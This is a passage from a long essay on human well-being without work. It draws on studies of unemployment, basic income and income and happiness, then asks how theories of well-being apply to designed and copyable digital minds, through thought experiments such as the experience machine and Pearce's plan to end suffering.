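Marienthal was a factory village about twenty miles from Vienna. Its factory closed in 1929, and almost every family lost its wages. When researchers arrived more than two years later, only one family in five had anyone in regular work, and three quarters lived on very small unemployment payments. Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days there, and one of them lived in the village for a time. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what they found.

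The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed fewer books from the workers' library. They also paid less attention to newspapers and gave up most of their clubs, though the cycling club grew because membership included insurance. The villagers mostly became resigned or apathetic, although political activists had expected unemployed people to rebel.

The villagers were also desperately poor, so this is weaker evidence against the writers on abundance than it looks. When a dog disappeared, its owner no longer bothered to report it, because someone had probably eaten it. Jahoda and colleagues sorted about a hundred families into four groups (unbroken, resigned, in despair and apathetic) and found that attitudes closely followed income. A family with 34 shillings a month, adjusted for its size, could still be unbroken, while those in the two worst groups had between 19 and 25. The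 villagers may have lost interest in books because they were hungry, as Maslow's theory predicts.

Comparing the men with the women helps separate the effects of poverty from those of idleness. The researchers secretly timed people walking along the main street and found that the men walked more slowly and stopped more often. The women were just as poor, but they had households to run, so Jahoda and colleagues considered them unpaid rather than unemployed. Having something necessary to do seems to have protected them. But people in 1931 probably thought less badly of a married woman without a job than of a man without one, so status as well as usefulness could explain the difference.

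### What a job supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in some shared purpose, status, and regular activity. If she was right, a government that replaced everyone's wages would still not have replaced these other benefits.

*The need for work* reports a survey of 998 people, representative of the German population. People with jobs, including unskilled manual workers, reported more structure, contact, shared purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers and retired people did. Unemployed people had less status than everyone else, but students, homemakers and retired people had about as much as workers. This suggests that people lose status by lacking a job when others expect them to have one, and nobody would expect that in a world where machines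 did all the work.

Marienthal has since been used to study the opposite change, from unemployment to work. In 2020 Austria started a programme there that guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, used random assignment within pairs of similar people and found that the programme improved participants' finances and other aspects of their well-being, though not their physical health. In a 2022 version of the paper, they also reported that people who were due to join already felt better, and had a greater sense of status and inclusion, than similar people in other towns. A daily timetable can't explain that, because they didn't have one yet. They may have been looking forward to the wages, or to being people with jobs.

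### Retirement and lottery wins

Retired people have lost the structure and company of a job but usually not their status. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after retiring, and the difference was that nobody expected them to work any more. This is some of the best evidence that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects.

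People can also keep a sense of purpose after they stop working. Stevenson cites Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), who found that people with low incomes felt more meaning and purpose after retiring. This isn't very surprising for someone who spent thirty years in a job they disliked. But retired people can look back on a career, and many regard their pension as something they earned. A twenty-year-old who had never been needed for anything might feel very different.

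Lottery winners can be any age, and they get their money by chance, which makes it easier to tell what effect the money had. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) cites lottery studies in which winning improved people's mental health, left it unchanged or possibly made it worse. Most of the studies it cites found that winners were more satisfied with their lives, including one by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini in which the improvement lasted. This is mild evidence that money people haven't worked for can be good for them. However, lottery players may be unusual, and winners can keep their jobs and whatever those jobs give them besides pay.

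### Monthly payments

Altman has often said that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces people in their jobs. That belief led to a large American trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the trial's effects on work and well-being. Bohmann and colleagues ran a similar trial in Germany and published updated results in March 2026. In both trials, researchers chose recipients at random from adults aged 21 to 40 when they joined.

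| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes, in households of about three | 107 people who lived alone on below-average incomes |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people who got money only for answering surveys |
| Payment for three years | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Effect on work | 1 to 2 hours a week less, and 4.1 percentage points fewer people in the labour market | No fall in the share of people in the labour market |
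| Effect on well-being | Higher in the first year, but not after that | Higher throughout, and still higher 18 months after the payments ended |

Among the German recipients, life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above two thirds of it. Sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle to above about 60%. Recipients also slept more, felt more autonomous and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Because there were only 107 recipients, the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

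The Americans spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time with friends, on self-improvement or with their children. They became more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more of them. These results don't support the idea that people with more money and time turn to higher pursuits, although $1,000 a month for three years is hardly enough to change someone's whole way of life.

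The money may have helped Germans so much more partly because each German controlled the whole sum, while the American payments had to support about three people, as Bohmann and colleagues point out. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger welfare state. Bohmann and colleagues note that the Americans were poorer, so if money simply mattered more to people with less of it, the payments should have helped the Americans more.

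Jahoda's theory suggests another explanation, which is that money may help people most when they already have the other things a job provides. Pathways to Work, a US government review, reports that only 58% of people in the American trial had jobs, while the German recipients kept working an average of 40 hours a week, according to the broadcaster DW. Nobody has tested this explanation, but Bohmann and colleagues also think that staying in work probably contributed to the gains.

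That weakens the German trial as evidence about life without work. In WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), Susann Fiedler, who helped lead the trial, says that even having the option to leave a job changes how people experience it. People in a fully automated economy would have no job to leave, so they couldn't benefit from that option.

Older trials provide better evidence about people who cut back on work. In the 1970s, researchers in the United States and Canada tested a *negative income tax*, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, reanalysed the results for two-parent families and found much larger effects on work than the small ones economists had long believed in. In New Jersey and Manitoba, women's employment fell by 17% to 26%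 and their working hours by 32% to 36%. Men worked 6% to 10% less in Manitoba, Denver and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey trial.

Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, reports that the Riddells used paper records from a Winnipeg archive to enlarge the Manitoba sample by 65%, to 821 couples. The records included answers about home life that nobody had analysed before. Families assigned to receive the payments were happier, and husbands and wives were more satisfied with their marriages. The gains were largest for women, who took part in more social activities and were 27% more satisfied with how the couple divided the housework.

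So people can work much less and be happier. But many of these women, like those in Marienthal, had children and a home to look after, and most of their husbands still had jobs. The payments also shrank as a family earned more, so some people may have worked less because working added less to the family's income.

In poorer countries, giving people cash can even lead them to work more. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash* (Knight, 2026) quotes a summary of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, where payments on average raised both work and psychological well-being. For example, a family may start a business once it can afford a sewing machine. We can learn from this how people escape poverty, but very little about what they would do after machines had ended it.

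### How much happier money makes people

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond $200,000. He and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 working Americans, who had reported how they felt at random moments through a phone app. For most people, each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness. Happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15% to 20%. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money does not relieve the remaining causes of misery in this group, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest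 30%, happiness rose even faster above $100,000.

Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they used yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had felt happy for much of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes, so the researchers could not tell the happy from the very happy.

People with higher incomes are happier, but the difference is small. In the study, median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues at higher incomes, but if it did, making someone a hundred times richer would add about eight points. A hedonist should therefore welcome abundance but not expect it alone to produce the wonderfully happy people of the common-sense utopia. The study included only people with jobs, and because it compared different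 people at one time, it doesn't show that income caused the difference.

### Meaning after AI

Stevenson separates happiness from meaning. Across countries, life satisfaction rises with income, with a correlation of about 0.8 between national averages and the logarithm of GDP per person, but meaning doesn't follow the same pattern. Like the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 132 countries found a greater sense of purpose in poorer countries, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for religion. Income was also only weakly related to whether people had felt proud or bored or had done something interesting the day before.

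The Japanese government recently began asking people how much *ikigai*, or sense of what makes life worth living, they have. Ikigai rises only slightly with income and is much more strongly linked to volunteering and taking part in the community. Stevenson concludes that AI could make everyone richer without protecting them from a loss of meaning. That is a reasonable reading, though people with more purpose may also be more likely to volunteer.

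Her most useful comparison is with housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners could have freed women from much of their work, but at first people expected cleaner homes and more elaborate meals instead. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. By then much of it no longer seemed necessary, and the writer Betty Friedan had called the resulting dissatisfaction "the problem that has no name". Friedan wanted women to use the time for education, public life, creative work and jobs. By the end of the century 60% of American women were in the labour force, up from less than a third.

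Stevenson expects AI to do something similar to office workers, first raising standards and then making their skills seem less valuable. The comparison works well for that period but is less reassuring about what comes next. Many women found new purpose in paid work, which a society that had automated everything could not offer. Stevenson would instead give people more recognition as parents, neighbours, coaches and friends. She observes that men who lost good jobs often withdrew from these roles too, so people may not take them up just because they have time.

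Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people need to struggle to find meaning. It illustrates this with *Brave New World* and the film *Wall-E*, whose characters were invented to make the point. Some evidence from real people suggests otherwise. The German recipients had an easier life and felt more purpose, and so did retired people who had been on low incomes. But the Germans still had work to do, and an easier life can include difficulty.

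A reader of the essay objected that people always find new sources of meaning, and warned that some of these could be extreme or hostile to outsiders. If so, surveys that measure only how much purpose people have would miss the problem, because fanatics would score very highly.

### Telling the losses apart

When people lose their jobs, they usually lose income, status, structure and usefulness all at once. An experiment could separate these. Suppose a company closes its factories in forty towns, and researchers offer the former workers 20 hours a week of repairing wheelchairs. They could then vary four things independently:

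- *Income*: half of the workers get their old wage, and half get ordinary unemployment benefit.
- *Status*: in half of the towns, the workers hold a fellowship that the mayor awards in public. In the others, they are officially unemployed.
- *Structure*: half of the workers have fixed shifts, and half choose their own hours.
- *Usefulness*: half of the workers repair wheelchairs for patients. The rest repair wheelchairs that another team will take apart again, and they know it.

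This gives sixteen combinations, but the researchers wouldn't need a large group for each, because every comparison would use all the workers. About 800 people would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from income, structure or usefulness. The estimate for status would depend more on the number of towns than on the number of people, since everyone in a town would have the same status. They would need about four times as many people to detect an equally large difference in how much usefulness matters to people with and without their old wage.

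Researchers should follow everyone for at least five years, since the Americans' gains had disappeared by the second year. An extra group could be paid the old wage to do nothing, which would show whether any regular activity is better than none. Another could repair wheelchairs for patients after learning that a machine would otherwise have done it better, which would come closest to the redundancy that worries Bostrom.

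Even these workers would have grown up expecting to work, and most people they knew elsewhere would still have jobs. To learn about people who had never expected to work, researchers would have to guarantee a whole town's income for a generation and follow the children born there.

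## What happens to each framework when minds can be redesigned

These studies were all of humans, and each framework relies on facts about human minds. Doyal and Gough assume that people need food and close relationships, and Yudkowsky assumes that they enjoy a challenge. If engineers could choose what a mind wants, feels and can do, these facts would become design choices. A framework might then be a good guide to how to treat existing minds but not help us decide which minds to create.

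### Three theories, three ideal minds

The three theories of well-being mostly have the same implications for how to help people today, but they would have very different ones for designed minds. Forethought imagines a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. The table compares one of these machines with two other invented minds.

| Designed mind | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
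|---|---|---|---|
| A happiness machine that feels constant bliss, knows nothing and wants nothing | Superb | No wants to satisfy | Poor, apart from the pleasure |
| A gravel sorter that wants only to sort gravel, does so all day, and feels mildly pleased | Slightly good | Superb | Very poor |
| A scholar with deep knowledge and loyal friends who is usually miserable and never gets what she wants most | Bad | Poor | Good in many respects |

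Suppose a computer can run either one rich, humanlike life or 1,000 happiness machines, each as happy as the person living the rich life. A hedonist who adds up well-being will think running the rich life wastes 99.9% of what the computer could achieve. Someone who thinks bliss is worth very little without knowledge or friendship will think running the machines wastes nearly everything. If society divides its computers equally, each gets about half what they hoped for, so neither would call the result near-best.

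The gravel sorters are a bigger problem for the preference theory than for the other theories. If satisfied wants make the world better, the easiest way to improve it is to create billions of beings whose wants are easy to satisfy. Counting only well-informed wants doesn't help, because a sorter who learned all about music and friendship would still want gravel. Nor can we appeal to what a sorter used to want, as we can with a person whose desires have shrunk, because a mind designed from scratch never wanted anything else. A preference theorist could decide that frustrated wants are bad and satisfied ones merely neutral. A planet of sorters would then be no better than an empty planet, but the same would be true of a planet of contented human beings.

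Objective-list theorists can say what the sorters lack, but they will find it harder to explain why friendship would be good for a being that could never care about it. They might do better to argue that creating sorters is a poor use of a planet, even if nothing is going badly for the sorters. To defend that claim, they would need an account of what makes the world good as well as a theory of well-being.

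### Would you plug in?

Philosophers have long used Nozick's experience machine thought experiment to argue against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, you forget that you plugged in. Friendly aliens look after the machines, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which would suggest that they care about more than how their lives feel.

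Most people refuse to enter the machine, but perhaps for the wrong reasons. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 84% of 79 students who read Nozick's earlier version preferred reality. About a third of them gave reasons that the story rules out, such as worrying that the machine might break. People may also prefer whatever life they already have, which is called status quo bias. According to *Reversal test*, Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested checking for this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard later put that question to students.

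| The choice | Share who favoured the machine |
|---|---|
| Leave ordinary life for Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Advise Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine and enjoyed that half much more | 55% |
| Advise Boris if he would be equally happy either way | 10% |

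The last result comes from *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017), which surveyed 81 people. Rowland attributes the whole pattern to many people's belief that pleasure matters most but contact with reality matters too. On this account, they will give up reality to escape a prison or to become much happier, but not if they gain nothing by it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that Boris's two possible lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. Someone who was 99% sure that hedonism was true should still have told him to choose it, in case the other 1% turned out to be right. So the result could show that people give reality some weight, but not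 how much.

Weijers concludes that his fairest version of the story is not strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, thinks the answers reflect how people trade off different things they care about, rather than a direct intuition about what is good for them. Nozick's story therefore no longer quickly refutes hedonism, but the surveys don't support it either.

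Designers could also create a population that longed to plug into the experience machine, and a preference theorist would then have to recommend it to all of them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes the blog Hands and Cities, points out that these stories often don't specify whether you know you are in a simulated world, how wrong you are about it, or whether anyone else is there. Two people who met inside a shared simulation could become real friends, and a simulated city might be a digital being's only home. So it seems more useful to ask whether a mind is deceived and whether its actions affect anyone else than whether its world runs on a computer. The happiness machines do badly on the second question, but the citizens of a digital city could do well on both.

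### Pearce's plan to end suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to redesign minds in a way that might satisfy all three theories. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of his talks, considers three methods: electrodes in the brain, better drugs and genetic engineering. Pearce mostly rejects electrodes because unvarying bliss would make people insensitive to what was happening around them. For example, a father who felt just as wonderful when his baby was crying would have little reason to pick her up.

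Pearce would instead use genes to raise the whole range of feeling. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he describes today's range as −10 to +10 and imagines one from +70 to +100. Burning a hand would still feel much worse than hearing a favourite song, so people would still learn to avoid hot stoves, but their worst moments would be far better than our best. Someone who preferred Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference and enjoy both more.

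The argument has four steps:

1. Better circumstances alone cannot lift people far above the level of happiness that their biology keeps returning them to.
2. Genetic changes could, and people would still be able to tell good from bad and keep most of their preferences.
3. Agony is urgent for whoever is in it, and nobody's agony matters less because it is someone else's.
4. So once we are able to, we ought to end involuntary suffering for every being that feels it.

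Pearce suspects that many people resist the idea of abolishing suffering mainly out of status quo bias. He asks what we would do if we met aliens who had lived without suffering for ages. Hardly anyone would urge them to bring it back.

The first step relies on hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to drift back towards their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. In 2007 Pearce said that people paralysed in accidents are typically no less happy six months later. But *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review which found that people adapted completely to marriage, but often not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that even marriage can have lasting effects. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) concluded that people's usual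 level of happiness can change, and that some people adapt much more than others.

Pearce's argument requires only that a much richer world would still contain a great deal of misery, which could be true even if people don't adapt completely to greater wealth. The small differences in happiness between rich and poor Americans make that easy to believe.

For the second step, he points to people who are extremely cheerful all their lives and also energetic and productive. His supporters cite Jo Cameron. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reported that she hardly felt pain, was missing a small stretch of DNA, and had high levels of anandamide, a substance in the body that acts somewhat like cannabis. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, she cries at sad films and has had only very mild accidents with stoves. Her case shows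 that one person can live well with almost no suffering. But she lives among people who feel pain and have filled the world with warnings about what causes it, so we can't tell how a society of people like her would manage.

In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Bostrom says there is something bad about all suffering but warns that much of it is useful. People whose worst days felt better than our best ones might put up with a terrible government. Pearce replies that misery tends to make people passive, while happier people explore more. That is true of depression, but anger, which is also unpleasant, has driven many reforms.

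The third step is very hard to reject for agony, but harder to accept for every unpleasant feeling. A widow at her husband's funeral might not want to be at +70. In one experiment, the share of people who would accept artificial happiness rose from 29% to 53% when researchers replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that changed only how people felt. Nearly half still refused, and some of them may have thought that feelings should fit what has happened.

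Pearce goes much further than his argument requires. He prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness, and told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off switch for all suffering, even if doing so ended all life. Someone who finds that view appalling can still accept the four steps, at least for severe pain and depression. The proposal is much more attractive than a universe of happiness machines because people would keep their knowledge, their friends and most of what they want.

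### Minds that someone can copy, pause or edit

People still disagree in late 2026 about whether any AI system has welfare. Suleyman denies that AIs feel anything, while Shevlin expects researchers to take the possibility seriously. Pearce agrees with Suleyman's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks ordinary digital computers can never combine information into a single experience, as brains do. When you watch a red ball roll past, for example, different brain cells respond to its colour and its movement, but you experience one thing. Few people share Pearce's theory of how brains do this, which relies on quantum physics. The theories of well-being also differ on what would count as evidence. A hedonist needs to know whether a system feels anything, but a preference theorist might say that a system with stable aims and no feelings can still fare well or badly.

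If digital minds do have welfare, it is hard to say what they would need. They would not need food, but they would need electricity, working hardware and protection from unwanted changes to their code. Doyal and Gough's definition of serious harm, being unable to pursue one's aims, covers these needs surprisingly well. Suppose someone pauses a digital woman for ten years. She feels nothing and wakes up unchanged, but her friends have moved on and she has missed ten years of her own projects, so she has suffered harm. If everyone she knew had been paused with her, it is much less clear what she would have lost.

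A company might copy a digital person, have the copy translate a contract for an hour, and then delete it. Forethought suggests that if death is bad in itself, deaths like this could happen on an enormous scale. But the original is still running and lacks only the copy's memories of that hour, so the deletion might be more like forgetting an hour than dying. Needs theorists have never had to decide which it is, because no human has died and left a nearly identical copy alive.

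Nussbaum's capability for political control has a similar problem. In a town of 10,000 human voters, a digital resident could make 10,000 copies of herself before an election and have a majority if each copy could vote. If the town instead gave all the copies one vote to share, thousands of people with different jobs, friends and opinions would still be sharing it twenty years later. Forethought mentions both the danger that digital beings will have too few rights and the danger that they will have enough to take control from humans.

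Survey averages would become almost meaningless. If a billion people rated their lives at 6 on average and someone added three billion copies of a person who rated hers at 10, the average would rise to 9 without anyone's life improving.

Redesigning minds would make it easier to feel that life is meaningful, but might make it harder to live a life that is. Pearce says that the more pleasurable an experience is, the more meaningful it seems. If he is right, an engineer could make counting paper clips seem profoundly meaningful, though on Metz's view it still wouldn't be. Copying minds would also complicate Bostrom's point that a mother is irreplaceable to her son. If she made a copy of herself, two women would remember teaching him to walk, and he might love both.

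Editing minds is most dangerous for a society that hopes to correct its mistakes, because a ruler could change people's values instead of censoring them. One safeguard would be to keep a copy of each person from before any major change and ask both versions whether the change was an improvement. Approval from the edited version alone would be poor evidence that it was. But the earlier version would also be a person, and might not want to be stored again afterward.

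### Apes and bananas

We have to judge all of this with the minds we have now. In another post on Hands and Cities, Carlsmith distinguishes *concrete* utopias, imagined in specific, human terms, from *sublime* ones, imagined as beyond our understanding. One of his friends has a concrete utopia in which he sits on a giant pile of pizza and plays video games all day. The common-sense utopia is much more appealing, but it is also concrete, because its people are recognisably like us and have better lives.

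Carlsmith worries that concrete utopias are too small. He quotes Bostrom, who imagined great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing "a lot of bananas" among the advantages. The apes would have been right about the bananas, but they would not have foreseen music, mathematics and nearly everything else that humans care about.

Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but can be so vague that nobody wants them. Carlsmith compares them to descriptions of heaven, where "eternal union with God" is harder to object to than angels singing hymns but less exciting than seeing your family again. He suggests starting from the best moments people have had and imagining going much further in the same direction. Forethought quotes the novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said of his experiences with epilepsy that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss. Such moments are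 good evidence that life can be much better than usual, but weaker evidence about how far the improvement could continue. People who value peace and quiet might also choose a different direction.

Forethought uses hedonic adaptation to explain why futures just within reach look nearly perfect. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether to trust people's judgement before or after they adapt. A man who recovers from a long illness and soon takes his health for granted may have been right at first about how much it mattered. Forethought also admits that the analogy with one person's happiness could be misleading, since people might never feel dissatisfied with a future that had lost most of its potential.

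The natural reply to Bostrom's story is that a good future must stay recognisable to us. If our descendants cared about nothing we can understand, it would be strange to call their success ours. Carlsmith accepts a version of this reply. He thinks that if we really understood the best future, however alien, we would see in it the love, joy and beauty we already value.

Whether we would approve of a future if we "really understood" it depends on what that understanding involves. An ape could probably not appreciate a string quartet without acquiring something close to a human brain, and its opinion would then no longer be an ape's. If our minds had to change a great deal before we could appreciate a future, we might approve of it only because of the changes. A future of beings who love sorting gravel would also pass this test, since anyone turned into one of them would love sorting gravel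 too.

A stricter test would allow changes only in small steps, continuing only while people approved of each step both before and after taking it. That would exclude the gravel sorters, because hardly anyone would agree to the first step towards becoming one. It would also exclude some good futures that nobody could approve of in advance. So we shouldn't reject a future just because it seems strange, but we should be very suspicious of one that people could reach only by having someone else rewrite their values.

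### Restating the frameworks for any mind

Most of the frameworks can be made general enough to cover designed minds, but each loses something.

| Framework | A version for any mind | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total value, for a hedonist | Add up how good every experience feels | We must know which systems feel anything, and how strongly |
| Needs | Provide whatever a mind must have to pursue its aims | The familiar list of needs goes, and minds with simple aims need very little |
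| Capabilities | Give each mind real options, including refusing edits | Someone must decide which abilities a designed mind is owed |
| Measured flourishing | Use separate scores for each kind of mind | Scores for different kinds of mind are no longer comparable |
| Purpose | Ask whether a mind's aims are worth pursuing | We need an account of worth that doesn't rely on what the mind enjoys |
| Course correction | Keep minds able to notice and reverse mistakes | Society must restrict some edits that people want |

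Theories of motivation can't be generalised in this way. Self-determination theory describes what humans need in order to do well, but an engineer could design a mind that did well without company. The engineer would choose that mind's motives as part of the design.

Hedonism is the easiest theory to extend, since a good feeling counts equally in any kind of mind. For the same reason, a hedonist who wanted to maximise total happiness would have reason to replace the people of the common-sense utopia with happiness machines, if the machines produced more happiness from the same resources. Needs and capabilities theorists could object on behalf of the people already living there. But if those people died out peacefully, neither theory would give their successors much reason to replace them with people like us.
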